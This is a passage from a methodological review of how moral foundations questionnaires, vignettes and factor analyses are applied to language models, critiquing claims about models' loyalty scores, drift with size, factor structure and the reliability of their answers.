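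An index can be useful without a single underlying factor. A consumer price index averages the prices of rent, bread and fuel, even though those prices have different causes. Researchers can likewise track whether a model's average answer to six fixed items changes between versions. But a price index weights its items by what households buy, and nothing comparable determines how much weight a language model's loyalty score should give to countries, families or teams. Researchers also have to show that the average is useful for each purpose, and one who reads it as how much the model values loyalty is again claiming a latent value.

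Another reply, which has support in psychometrics, is that a structure found among people implies nothing about a single system. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2003) argue that factor models of differences between people do not apply to the individual person. A factor may explain why one person scores higher than another without describing anything that happens inside either of them. A relationship found across people can even reverse within one person. For example, people who exercise more tend to have lower resting heart rates, but a person's heart rate rises during exercise.

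The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected in 2015 that if a latent variable is a cause, it must be a cause within individuals. Borsboom's reply, *What is causal about individual differences?*, restates the between-person interpretation but credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models. If Weinberger is right, a factor found in human data is at least a hypothesis about processes inside a person, though still not about processes inside a language model.

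This reply rules out the human evidence for the profile along with the evidence against it. If nothing carries over from people, a researcher can't use the scoring key, the names of the foundations, the averages for moderate Americans or the correlations with politics. Nor can a researcher dismiss the poor factor analyses as irrelevant and then call a model conservative because its scores resemble those of human conservatives.

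The reply is also too strong, because some human evidence concerns the items themselves. The item on inherited wealth mixes fairness with a political opinion no matter who answers it. Models also learn from human text and may reproduce some human patterns of association. The human results therefore give reason to suspect particular items, but they can't show how a model will respond to them.

According to Borsboom and colleagues, a claim about processes within an individual needs a measurement model that represents those processes. This requirement may be easier to meet for language models than for people because, as Sühr and colleagues point out, researchers can intervene on a language model directly, for example by changing the order of the answer options or fixing its training data.

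The remaining reply is to compare items instead of foundations, as Haslett and colleagues did when they correlated a model's list of answers with a person's. This avoids the disputed grouping and would distinguish A from B. But the result depends on which items the questionnaire includes. If it had ten items about country instead of two or three, attachment to country would count several times as much toward the similarity. The method also requires measurement invariance for each item. And it can't place a model that gives the same answer to everything, because correlation is undefined for a list without variation.

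Item comparisons also support conclusions only about the statements in the questionnaire. A researcher who uses A's answers about a country's history to predict its answer to a question about flags or treason has to assume that something links these questions. A factor is one candidate for that link, so researchers need a factor model again when they generalize beyond the items.

The inheritance argument therefore refutes claims about latent values when the human factor model is their only justification. It doesn't affect reports of what a language model answered, and it affects an index only when someone interprets the index as more than an average. Predictions of conduct need to be tested against data about language models' conduct.

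### "Models undervalue loyalty"

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Peter Kirgis had 21 models rate 116 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes and compared their ratings with the average ratings of an American sample. The largest difference was for loyalty violations, which the models rated as less wrong than people did. This comparison uses only the answers and their averages, so it doesn't depend on a factor model.

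The word "undervalue" adds two claims. One is that a weak concern for loyalty produced the low ratings. Kirgis himself suggests another explanation, which is that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, and developers train models directly to be honest. In one vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A model that cares about loyalty as much as people do could rate this leniently because the employee is telling the truth. Researchers could test this with pairs of vignettes in which the same disloyal act involves a lie in one and a true statement in the other. If models were lenient only about the true statements, weak concern for loyalty would be the wrong explanation.

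Models may also value loyalty only under certain conditions. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models ranked loyalty below care and fairness but did not reject it. They praised loyalty for sustaining cooperation and criticised it when it protects wrongdoing. An average score over vignettes can't distinguish a weak value from a conditional one, because the score depends on how many vignettes meet the condition.

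The other added claim is that the human average is the right amount of loyalty. Defending it requires a moral argument, which no factor model can provide, and a choice of population, since liberals and conservatives in the same country differ on loyalty.

Other instruments give different results. *LLM Ethics Benchmark* (2025) scores five models and a human baseline from 0 to 100 on each foundation. The models' average is 5.5 points below the baseline for loyalty, but 7.2 below for authority and 7.4 for purity. These scores measure performance, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean that a model gives the foundation little weight. In *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026), loyalty had a relatively strong positive correlation with human annotations, while care had a negative one on average. This is compatible with the vignette results because a correlation doesn't depend on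 the average level.

Taken as a prediction, "models undervalue loyalty" might mean that a model will disclose an employer's secrets or side with outsiders against its user. To support that prediction, researchers would have to measure this behavior in a range of models and show that those with lower loyalty ratings do these things more often.

### "Larger models drift from human values"

Kirgis also reports that larger and more capable models are further from the human baseline, with lower ratings for loyalty and authority and higher ones for care, fairness and liberty. In his summary he says this trend holds for every provider, but in his results section he says almost every provider. He compares two to six models per provider. Newer models differ from older ones in training data and methods as well as size, so the trend doesn't show that size is the cause. Kirgis acknowledges that he can't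 identify the cause from his study and that a single human sample is a limited baseline.

The choice of factor model can affect whether a language model's values appear to have changed between versions. Suppose that B is a small language model, A is its larger successor, and the human average on every item is 3. Both have a standard loyalty score of exactly 3, so that score shows no drift. Under the seven-foundation model, A has moved to two points below the human average on loyalty to country and one point above it on loyalty to clan.

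A small model that hardly distinguishes between the items can also look close to people, because human averages often lie near the middle of a scale, as Sühr and colleagues point out. A model that answers 3 to every item of the MFQ-30 differs from moderate Americans' averages by only 2.3 points in total across the five foundations. One that averages 4.2 on care and fairness, 2.0 on loyalty and authority, and 1.2 on purity differs by 3.9 points, although many liberals might recognise its profile as their own. If larger models simply respond more to the items' content, their scores can move away from the average while still reflecting human values.

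Individual people also differ from the human average. If we express scores on six foundations in human standard deviations, the typical (root mean square) distance of a person from the average is √6, or about 2.4, regardless of how the foundations correlate. A model at a distance of 2 would be closer to the average than a typical person. To show that models fall outside the human range, researchers would have to compare the models' distances with those of individual people, including people from several countries.

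*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) states the opposite, citing Abdulhai and colleagues for the finding that larger models match human moral and political values more closely. In their study, the two largest GPT-3 versions were closer to their nearest human group than the mid-sized Curie was, in all three human samples. But the smallest version, Babbage, was also closer than Curie in all three, so the distance did not fall steadily with size.

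The two statements are based on different models, questions and human samples, so they don't directly contradict each other. A fair test would compare models of several sizes from the same family, all given the same training after pre-training, and report their answers to each item. To interpret any trend as a change in values, researchers would also need to show that the items relate to the same factors in small and large models.

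## Factor and component analyses with language models as respondents

Factor analysis needs many respondents whose answers differ, and with language models it is unclear what should count as a respondent. A researcher can question many models, give one model many personas, or ask one model the same questions hundreds of times. Software will extract factors from any of these sets of answers, but the factors mean different things depending on which set they come from.

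| Respondents | Why the answers differ | What a factor would describe |
|---|---|---|
| Different models | Training data, training methods, size | How models differ from each other |
| Personas of one model | The character in the prompt | Which traits the model combines when it plays a role |
| Repeated runs of one model | Random sampling, and earlier answers in the same conversation | Which of the model's answers waver together |

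A set of different language models comes closest to a sample of people, but it is hard to assemble enough of them. Kenny cites a guideline of five respondents per free parameter, which means the five-factor model of the MFQ-30 needs about 500 respondents. The largest sample in the studies below has 50 language models from 16 developers, and models from the same developer tend to share data and methods. Personas and repeated runs can add any number of rows to the data, but not new models.

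Some researchers pool different models and different personas in one analysis, which can hide the pattern in each. Suppose loyalty and authority scores correlate at .60 between models but at -.20 between personas of the same model, and each source accounts for half the variance in each score. The pooled correlation is then .20, which matches neither the correlation between models nor the one between personas.

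### Repeated runs of one model

In *Perils and opportunities in using large language models in psychological research*, Abdurahman, Atari and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 complete the MFQ-2 questionnaire 1,000 times and compared the results with the 19-nation data from the questionnaire's original study. The model's scores on the six foundations had 43 to 121 times less variance than people's, even at the settings that made its answers most variable. The correlations between the foundations also differed substantially from those in the human data.

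Abdurahman and colleagues compare this procedure to asking one participant the same question again and again. A language model gives every possible answer an internal score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

p(i) = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zₖ/T)

The researcher chooses the temperature T. Suppose a model is choosing between 4 and 5 and scores 5 higher by 2. It answers 5 in 88% of runs at a temperature of 1, and in 98% at a temperature of 0.5. The variance of its answers falls by a factor of about six, although the model is the same. Variance across runs therefore measures how strongly the model favours one answer at a given setting, rather than disagreement between respondents, as it would in a human sample.

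GPT-3.5 was unusually consistent even compared with one person answering repeatedly. If a scale has a retest reliability of .80, one person's scores over repeated sittings have about a fifth of the variance found across the population, while GPT-3.5's scores had at most a forty-third of that population variance.

Correlations across runs are even harder to interpret. If a researcher asks each item in a separate conversation, the answers grouped into one run are independent of each other, so the expected correlation between any two items is zero. If the model answers all the items in one conversation, its earlier answers influence the later ones, and correlations can appear. Lin attributes that kind of consistency to the way models continue a text and does not count it as evidence of an underlying trait.

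Variation between runs is a poor way to look for moral foundations, so the unfamiliar correlations in GPT-3.5's answers are weak evidence that the model lacks them. The correlations are much better evidence for Abdurahman and colleagues' main point, that researchers can't replace a diverse human sample with repeated runs of one model.

### Personality questionnaires as a precedent

Researchers have tested human factor models more thoroughly on personality questionnaires. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models, as well as answers from 365 British adults. One questionnaire, the HEXACO-60, measures six personality traits with ten items each. The other, the Dark Side of Humanity Scale, has 42 items on traits such as psychopathy and sadism. The models answered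 both questionnaires in a single prompt, at temperatures drawn at random between 0 and 1.

For most of these data, the researchers could not fit the human model at all:

| Respondents | HEXACO-60, six-factor model | Dark Side of Humanity Scale |
|---|---|---|
| People | CFI .75, RMSEA .07 | Suitable for factor analysis |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Impossible solution, with factor correlations above 1 | Items shared too little variance |
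| GPT-4 | No solution | Items shared too little variance |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Some items had no variation | Some items had no variation |

The human CFI of .75 is also poor, and similar to many results for the five-factor model of the MFQ-30. A CFI of .70 for the models would therefore have suggested that the questionnaire has problems with any respondent. But the exploratory analysis of the human answers mostly recovered the intended traits, while the analyses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave largely arbitrary groups of items. For both models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, where agreement counts against the trait.

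The varying temperature could have caused some of this. A higher temperature spreads answers away from the model's most likely option, so answers to items where that option is extreme move toward the middle of the scale together, whatever the items' content. Peereboom and colleagues therefore collected another 401 sets of answers from each model at each of ten fixed temperatures. They found no sensible structure in those either.

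Sühr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*. As Lin summarizes their results, the human factor models fit poorly, and language models sometimes agreed both that they were extroverts and that they were introverts. If respondents differ mainly in how readily they agree, their answers to these two statements correlate positively. Reverse-scoring the introvert item, as the scoring key requires, makes the correlation negative, and the two items no longer fit on one extraversion factor. A factor made of reverse-scored items, like the one Peereboom and colleagues found, could arise in the same way. In the MFQ-30 and the MFQ-2, which have no such items, a tendency to agree would raise all the foundation scores together.

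Peereboom and colleagues also show that correlations between total scores can mislead. Among people, honesty and humility correlated negatively with the four dark traits, at between -.33 and -.57. GPT-4's correlations were also negative, at about -.23, so a researcher who looked only at total scores might have called the questionnaires valid for GPT-4. For GPT-3.5, all four correlations were positive, at .40 or .41. These nearly identical values suggest that one response habit produced them, rather than four separate traits.

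Peereboom and colleagues treat each model as a population to sample from, but acknowledge that this may be wrong. If a model is more like one individual, repeated runs can't reveal a factor structure, and a failure to find one is no evidence that the model lacks the trait.

### Twenty-one models and the moral vignettes

In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis gave moral vignettes to 21 models from six providers, treating each model as a respondent. On average, the models rated vignettes about care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and those about loyalty, authority and sanctity (the purity foundation) less harshly. Kirgis describes this as a liberal slant.

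He then tested whether the foundations form the two groups that moral foundations theorists describe. He averaged each model's ratings for each foundation and calculated rank correlations between the averages. Loyalty, authority and sanctity correlated strongly with each other, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. Loyalty and fairness correlated only weakly, which also fits the theory. Contrary to the theory, care correlated strongly with sanctity and authority but not with fairness.

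Kirgis concludes that the results give some support to using moral foundations theory with language models. He suggests that care behaves differently because every provider tries to prevent toxic output. That may be true, but it is an explanation for a failed prediction, since the individualizing group consists only of care and fairness, and the two did not group together in the models' answers. The models' answers lacked the link that exploratory analyses find most consistently in people's answers to the MFQ-30.

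The instrument may partly explain why care and fairness separate, since its fairness vignettes are closer to proportionality, which counts as a binding foundation in the MFQ-2. To find out whether the separation comes from the models or the vignettes, researchers would have to calculate the same correlations from individual people's ratings of the same vignettes.

The sample is also small. With 21 independent models, a rank correlation has to reach about .44 to be statistically significant. Kirgis writes that he used each model's averages, but his caption labels the correlations "by Model Provider". If he used one set of averages per provider, there are only six data points, and the threshold is about .89. Even if he used all 21 models, the evidence is weaker than 21 independent models would provide, because six come from OpenAI and four each from Anthropic and Google, and Kirgis found that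 models cluster by provider.

Some of the correlations may come from how severely each model rates everything. If each foundation average is the sum of a model's overall severity and a part specific to that foundation, and the two have equal variance, every pair of foundations correlates at .50 even if the foundations have nothing else in common. Models do seem to differ in severity. On the social norms vignettes, which describe behaviour that is odd but not immoral, the Grok and Meta models gave ratings at least as severe as people's, while the other models gave ratings near zero. Severity alone can't explain why some pairs correlated weakly, but it could account for much of the agreement among loyalty, authority and sanctity. Kirgis could test this by subtracting each model's average rating from its scores before correlating them.

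He also ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which respondents differ most. Unlike factor analysis, it doesn't separate variation the items share from variation specific to each item. The first direction mostly reflected loyalty, and the second contrasted sanctity with fairness and liberty. That contrast resembles the distinction found in humans between binding and individualizing foundations, and it is the result that best fits the theory.

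However, the components may also reflect how Kirgis calculated the scores. For most OpenAI models and the xAI models, he used the probabilities of the three most likely answers, and for the others he averaged ten answers. The published formula multiplies each of the three ratings by its probability and adds the results, without dividing by the total probability. If the ratings 3, 2 and 4 have probabilities of .5, .3 and .1, the formula gives 2.5, but dividing by .9 would give 2.8. The effect is probably small, because three of the five options usually cover nearly all the probability, and the xAI models, which were scored the same way, were among the closest to people. But it lowers scores only for some providers, and the OpenAI models had particularly low loyalty ratings.

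Kirgis takes the variation between models as a sign that the theory has explanatory power, but models would also differ if he had sorted the vignettes into six groups at random. A better test would be whether two loyalty vignettes correlate more strongly across models than a loyalty vignette and an authority vignette do. His 116 vignettes form 6,670 pairs, though 21 models would give only a rough estimate of each pair's correlation.

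### One component across 45 questionnaires

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, used more models and a much wider range of questions. They gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models, one item at a time, and reduced each questionnaire to a single score per model. In a principal component analysis of these scores, the first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. With random scores for the same number of models and questionnaires, the first component would account for only about 8%, so chance can't explain the result.

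The component spans subjects that psychologists treat as separate, such as empathy, mindfulness and the need for closure. Plisiecki and colleagues call it the Pinocchio dimension, because it partly reflects how readily a model describes itself as having inner experiences. They had three psychology students, who didn't know the hypothesis, rate the content of 300 items. Models high on the component tended to give higher ratings to items about inner life and lower ratings to items that make the respondent look good. The link with social desirability was stronger (a standardized coefficient of -.41, compared with .23 for inner life). Six such properties together explained 22.1% of the differences between items in how they relate to the component.

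As further evidence, when the researchers asked the models to answer as a typical human, the variance between models fell by about 61%, and it fell especially far on some items about imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave more weight to the items with the largest falls correlated at .86 with the component. The models' answers thus differ less on what people feel than on whether the models report such feelings themselves, although asking them to imitate a typical person probably makes answers more uniform in general.

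The 45 questionnaires include the MFQ-30, but the main analysis reduces it to one score, a weighted sum based on its first factor. The dominant component therefore can't show whether loyalty and authority are separate in models, or whether any of the foundations are. The 47.1% figure also applies to questionnaire scores, not individual answers. The first factor of the MFQ-30 explains only 23.5% of the variance in its items, and the component would explain only part of that.

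The appendix reports some results for the MFQ-30 alone. Of the 50 models, 34 answered every item, and their answers gave two factors. Based on the reported shares, the second factor covers about 10% of the variance. The published summary gives the number and size of the factors but not the items that load on them, so we can't tell whether they match the individualizing and binding groups. One of them could just as well reflect a habit of agreeing, or a difference between relevance and judgment items.

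Finding two factors also does not rule out five foundations, because small factors are hard to tell from noise in a sample this small. The analysis had only 34 respondents for 32 items, including the two check items. Random answers from a sample of that size give a first component with about 11% of the variance, compared with about 4% for random answers from 2,039 people to 30 items.

The answers were also noisy, since the models answered at a temperature of 1. Three items from anxiety questionnaires happened to appear twice, and the models gave the same answer both times in 70.5% of cases. The two sets of answers correlated at .55. If moral items are about as noisy, two items that would correlate at .50 across models without noise would correlate at only about .28.

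Finding factors in models' answers is not enough to show that the questions measure something. Another of the questionnaires, Gavagai, has eight items about a made-up word and comes from a 2020 paper called *A valid and reliable measure of nothing*. The models' answers to it also gave two factors, the first covering 27.9% of the variance. This doesn't mean that Gavagai has a better structure than the MFQ-30, because a first factor reaches such a share more easily with eight items than with 32.

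The shared component is a particular concern for care scores. When models answered as themselves, they disagreed much more on some items, including those about having a soft heart, feeling little sympathy, and almost feeling another person's pain. The MFQ-2 has similar care items, such as one about being empathetic toward people who have suffered. A model that avoids claiming feelings may score low on that item, and one that tries to look good may score high, regardless of how much weight either gives to suffering. The MFQ-30's relevance items should have less of this problem because they are about considerations rather than the respondent's feelings.

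Plisiecki and colleagues suggest that the component comes from the later stages of training, when companies teach models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human. They did not test this explanation, and they point out that models from the same company can differ widely. For example, GPT-5.4 scored 1.42 on the component and GPT-5.4-Pro scored -10.34.

### Structures built from models' own output

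If human questionnaires don't suit language models, researchers can try to derive the dimensions from what models write. In *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected value-laden text from models and used other language models to identify the values in it. They then measured these values in the free-text answers of 33 models. Each model answered under 21 prompts that steered it toward particular values, which gave 693 "subjects".

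A principal component analysis produced five factors: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality. They don't match the moral foundations. Empathy, equity and equality load on social responsibility. This resembles how care and fairness combine in people, but differs from what Kirgis found. Teamwork and unity, which sound like loyalty, also load on social responsibility. None of the five factors is close to purity.

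Ye and colleagues compared their system with two versions of Schwartz's values, using confirmatory factor analysis:

| Structure | CFI | RMSEA |
|---|---|---|
| Five factors from models' output | .68 | .12 |
| Schwartz, four broad values | .56 | .10 |
| Schwartz, ten values | .23 | .11 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that their system fits better. It has the highest CFI of the three, but .68 is far below the usual cut-off and about as low as the worst results for the five-factor model of the MFQ-30 in people. Its RMSEA is also the highest and would count as poor even by lenient standards. If all three structures had been fitted to the same variables and answers, the one with the highest CFI would almost certainly have had the lowest RMSEA. The fit indices are therefore not directly comparable. Ye and colleagues tested their own system on half of the data and Schwartz's on all of it.

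The test also favoured the new system in other ways. Ye and colleagues built it from the other half of the data and dropped values that didn't load clearly. For Schwartz's system, they assigned each word to a value using an embedding model, which measures similarity of meaning. A poor fit might therefore be due to that sorting and not to Schwartz's theory.

The 693 subjects are also equivalent to far fewer than 693 independent respondents, because they combine 33 models with 21 prompts, and the prompts encourage certain values to appear together. The language model that rates the text could add further correlations. If it tends to score empathy high wherever it scores equity high, the two values will correlate even if the models that wrote the text treat them separately. Ye and colleagues report that this rater agrees with psychologists about 90% of the time, but the remaining errors could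 still follow such a pattern.

Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, started from human viewpoints instead. They used Q methodology, in which respondents sort statements into a fixed number of places from highest to lowest priority. The researcher then correlates whole sortings with each other, so each factor groups people with similar priorities rather than related items. The format prevents respondents from rating everything highly, because only eight of the 140 moral statements can go in the top column.

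Thirty-five people sorted the statements, and the researchers identified three viewpoints among them, which they named empathic protection, civic decency, and liberty and accountability. Twelve language models each ranked the same statements ten times at each of two temperatures. For each model and temperature, Zheng and colleagues extracted three components from the ten rankings and compared the resulting arrangement of statements with the human one. The match was weak, ranging from .04 to .37 on one measure, where 1 is perfect agreement, and from -.04 to .18 on a stricter one.

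The human arrangement, however, comes from disagreement between people, while the model arrangement comes from inconsistency between runs of a single model. A model with firm and entirely human priorities would produce ten identical rankings, making the comparison impossible. This happened in five of the 24 conditions, including all four for two of the Qwen models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost perfectly consistent and matched the human structure poorly, as we would expect if the little variation left was noise.

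Zheng and colleagues also compared each model's average ranking with the three human viewpoints, which avoids this problem. The best match for each condition had a median correlation of .14 and a maximum of .33, so the models' priorities did not closely resemble any of the viewpoints. But the rankings may not reflect stable priorities. When the researchers reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its average rankings under the different wordings correlated at .10 at one temperature and .30 at the other. Some of the poor match may also come from models doing the task badly, because putting 140 statements in strict order is hard.

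To use Q methodology as psychologists use it with people, researchers could treat each model as one respondent, use its average ranking as its response, and look for groups of models with similar priorities. Twelve models would be a small sample, but the variation would at least be between respondents.

### Results closer to the human structure

Some researchers have found the same factors very clearly in language models' answers as in people's. Yibai Li, Xiaolin Lin and colleagues, whose paper shares the main title *AI Psychometrics* with Pellert and colleagues' paper, gave four models a consumer survey about product recommendations on Amazon. Its 13 items measure how useful the recommendations are, how easy they are to use, and whether the respondent intends to buy again. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Llama 3 had loadings between .75 and .94 on the intended factors, similar to the range of .78 to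 .93 in a sample of 248 people. Only Llama 2 did clearly worse, with one loading of .48.

The way the researchers created variation probably explains much of this success. In each of 500 runs per model, they picked a random question and assigned it a random answer. The model then answered the remaining questions in random order, seeing all the earlier answers each time. If the assigned answer was strong disagreement that recommendations are easy to understand, a consistent answer to the next question about ease of use would also be low. The factors therefore show that the model recognizes which questions belong together, but not that it has an attitude to Amazon's recommendations, because the researchers supplied the initial attitude at random.

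The relationships between the factors also matched the human results less closely than the loadings did. Among people, ease of use predicted the intention to buy much more strongly than usefulness did, with coefficients of .65 and .22. In all four models, usefulness was the stronger predictor. In GPT-4o, its coefficient was .46, compared with .30 for ease of use. Li and colleagues count this as agreement because all the coefficients were positive and significant.

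A moral questionnaire given in this way might well produce a clean loyalty factor, since models can often tell from an item's wording what it measures. Familiarity can have a similar effect. Lin notes that models can show stable factors on well-known inventories, but that these factors can disappear when the prompts depart from familiar phrasing.

Results that don't rely on questionnaire answers are more promising. Lin describes an earlier study by Ye's group that measured values in free text and largely reproduced Schwartz's circle. In another study, researchers gave models detailed scenarios with a choice of actions, and agreeableness had a strong negative relationship with the dark traits, as in people. Lin concludes that unsuitable methods, rather than the absence of the trait, may explain some failures to find human structure.

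Such methods make it harder for a model to produce the right pattern by recognizing a familiar item, and they could be adapted to the moral foundations. Researchers would still need enough different models and would have to make sure the pattern doesn't come from the language model that scores the text.

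## Reliability of models' answers and their relation to behaviour

Even without a settled factor model, a loyalty score would be informative if it stayed the same however researchers asked the questions, and if models with higher scores gave advice that put more weight on loyalty. In the studies so far, models answer consistently when researchers repeat a prompt but less consistently when researchers reverse the answer options, and the scores predict models' behaviour poorly. Moral questionnaires also predict people's behaviour poorly, so the questionnaires may be partly responsible.

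### Repeating and rewording the questions

Shao and colleagues gave nine models, including GPT-5.4, the MFQ-30 and six other scales five times in English and five times in Chinese. Most models answered consistently enough that the researchers could identify the model from a set of its answers. Changing the language affected the answers more than repeating the questions did. In Chinese, scores tended to be higher for loyalty, authority and purity, and lower for fairness.

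High repeatability can hide missing answers. After several retries, 15.3% of the MFQ-30 answers were still missing or invalid. Across all seven scales, the share ranged from 1.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 37.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2. On the MFQ-30, 21.7% of purity answers and 26.7% of loyalty answers were missing or invalid, so the average loyalty score is based on about 4.4 of the six items. If one model skips the two items about its country, its score reflects only its answers about family, team and group, and isn't comparable with the score of a model that answers all six.

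The most thorough test of both reliability and behaviour is *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, which Jana Jung, Marlene Lutz and colleagues presented in March 2026. They gave 17 models the MFQ-30, a sexism questionnaire and a questionnaire on racism towards Black Americans, one item at a time, with five random seeds. Then they reworded the items, reversed the order of the answer options, or ended the prompt with "Your answer?" instead of "Your answer:". They measured how many answers stayed exactly the same. The table gives the MFQ-30 results for 13 of the models, all with open weights.

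| Change | Lowest share of unchanged answers | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final punctuation | .61 | .90 | .97 |
| Reworded items | .41 | .64 | .85 |
| Reversed answer options | .40 | .58 | .72 |

The punctuation test gives a rough idea of how often answers change by chance, since models sample their answers at random. It suggests that chance explains only a small part of the other two results. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, which are not among the 13, kept only 71% and 67% of their answers when the punctuation changed.

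Models and people both change some of their answers when items are reworded. Jung and colleagues had 144 Americans answer both versions and found that the models, despite a seemingly poor average of .64 for reworded items, were about as consistent as the Americans. Some of the new wordings shift the meaning. For example, the item about doing something disgusting became one about behaving "in a vile way", which sounds more like a moral judgment.

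The standard for matching people was lenient, because a model failed only if it would have been an outlier among the human participants. If human consistency were normally distributed, fewer than one person in 200 would score low enough to fail. However, the participants answered both versions in one session and may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

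Changing an answer when the options are reversed is a clearer failure, because the reversal leaves the meaning unchanged. The researchers did not test this on their own participants, but they cite earlier work in which the order hardly affected people's answers. A model that chooses by position might pick the last option each time, so its answer would change from 5 to 0 when the order is reversed. Gemma 3 1B, the smallest model, changed every answer on the racism scale, as we would expect if its answers did not depend on the content.

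Some researchers average the two orders to cancel this bias, but the average can't reveal a value that the answers didn't reflect. A model that always picks the last option would average 2.5 on every item, or 15 out of 30 on each foundation. That is within 1.5 points of moderate Americans' averages for loyalty and authority. Such a model could look politically moderate on these two foundations even though its answers didn't depend on what the statements said.

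The share of unchanged answers also doesn't reflect the size of each change, so a change from 4 to 5 counts the same as one from 0 to 5. It shows that answers depend on the format, but not how much the foundation scores change.

### The effect of role-play

Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, compared random variation with the effect of playing a character. They gave the MFQ-30 to 15 models, each under 100 short persona descriptions, and asked every question ten times at a low temperature of 0.1. For each persona and item, σ is the standard deviation of the ten answers. For each item, τ is the standard deviation of the personas' average answers. The two measures are then

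Robustness = 1 / (average σ)

Susceptibility = average τ

Robustness ranged from 3.3 for DeepSeek V3 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If one of ten answers differs from the rest by a point, σ is .32. DeepSeek V3's answers varied about as much as if this happened for every combination of persona and item, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's as if it happened for one combination in 34. Each foundation score averages six items, which reduces the noise further. If errors on different items were independent, even DeepSeek V3's foundation scores would vary by only about .13 points between runs.

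Susceptibility varied much less, from .66 for GPT-4o mini to 1.04 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. For comparison, the authority scores in Harper and Rhodes's second sample imply that people's answers to a typical authority item have a standard deviation of about 1.4. The personas therefore shifted the models' answers somewhat less than people's answers differ from each other.

Individual personas can affect scores more than the choice of model does. Averaged across models, the authority score was 4.58 with one persona and 1.64 with another. Without a persona, the 15 models' scores ranged from 1.60 to 3.20. Costa and colleagues chose the two personas because their effects were large, but the comparison shows that a profile describes a model together with its prompt. The same model may have a different profile when a company deploys it as a game character or a customer service agent.

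A stable score also isn't necessarily meaningful, since a model that answers 2 to everything has infinite robustness. Without a persona, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest care score, 2.0 compared with an average of 4.1. Its reported standard errors for fairness (1.00) and purity (.50) are what would result if it had answered only two items on each scale. For example, fairness ratings of 2 and 4 would give a standard error of 1.00. Refusals may therefore have removed most of its answers. If so, its profile isn't comparable with those of the other models.

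Costa and colleagues attribute robustness mainly to post-training, because a model's family explained 96% of the variation in log robustness. They attribute susceptibility to pre-training because it varied little and showed no clear link to family. These explanations are plausible but untested. Models in one family share much of their pre-training data as well as their post-training, so researchers would have to compare versions of the same model before and after post-training to separate the two effects.

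### The questionnaire and the vignettes in 2024

Researchers can test whether questionnaire scores mean anything beyond the questionnaire by comparing them with judgments of specific acts. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?*, gave the MFQ-30 and 68 of the Moral Foundations Vignettes to four models. Gemini Pro and Llama 2 did not produce valid results. GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 were reasonably consistent within each instrument, compared with people, but their ratings of the vignettes contradicted the values in their questionnaire answers.

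Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, though they grant that deception is probably a poor description of what models do. Their example is someone who rates fairness as highly relevant but sees nothing wrong with copying answers in an exam or taking a shortcut in a marathon. But one of the two fairness items in the example is about whether people were treated differently, which concerns equality, while the exam and the marathon are closer to proportionality. Equality and proportionality are nearly unrelated in MFQ-2 answers from mostly American respondents, so part of the apparent hypocrisy may come from treating fairness as a single foundation.

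That explanation isn't enough on its own, because human scores on the questionnaire do predict ratings of the matching vignettes. But two models, both long out of date, are far too few to show whether models with higher fairness scores judge unfairness more harshly. Jung and colleagues summarise the study as finding reasonable validity but low reliability, nearly the opposite of what Nunes and colleagues report.

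### Advice on real dilemmas

Ratings of vignettes are still answers on a scale, so Jung and colleagues compared questionnaire scores with tasks closer to everyday use. For moral foundations, they asked models for advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's underperformance to a manager. The dilemmas for care, fairness and loyalty came from the DailyDilemmas dataset, and those for authority and purity came from advice forums on Reddit. They then used GPT-4o to classify whether each piece of advice favoured a particular action. A model's score on a foundation was the share of dilemmas in which it recommended the action that fits the foundation or advised against one that violates it.

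The researchers had to drop one model, Centaur, because it did not follow the instructions well enough. The other 16 had these scores:

| Foundation | Lowest advice score | Average | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .44 | .56 | .64 |
| Fairness | .59 | .65 | .71 |
| Loyalty | .32 | .37 | .46 |
| Authority | .23 | .28 | .34 |
| Purity | .39 | .51 | .57 |

For each of the five foundations, the rank correlation between questionnaire scores and advice scores was negative or weakly positive. A high authority score on the MFQ-30, for example, was a poor predictor of whether a model would advise someone to defer to an authority figure.

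The low average for authority depends on the dilemmas used, so it doesn't show that models reject authority. People who ask strangers whether to stand up to their boss may often have good reason to do so. Only the comparison between models is informative, and the models differed little. Judging by the published standard deviations, though, random variation between seeds accounts for only 12% to 26% of the differences in advice scores, so it isn't the main problem.

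The scoring may be a bigger problem. When GPT-4o judged a piece of advice ambiguous, the model being tested got no credit, so a model that often avoids taking sides scores low on every foundation. Gemma 3 1B had the lowest scores for care, authority and purity, and the second-lowest or close to it for the other two. It may have given less weight to all five foundations, or its advice may have been less definite.

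GPT-4o's judgments matched human labels in 88 of 100 cases. Its errors occurred mostly with long answers, so models that write more may have less accurate scores. Errors that were equally common for every model would have little effect on the ranking.

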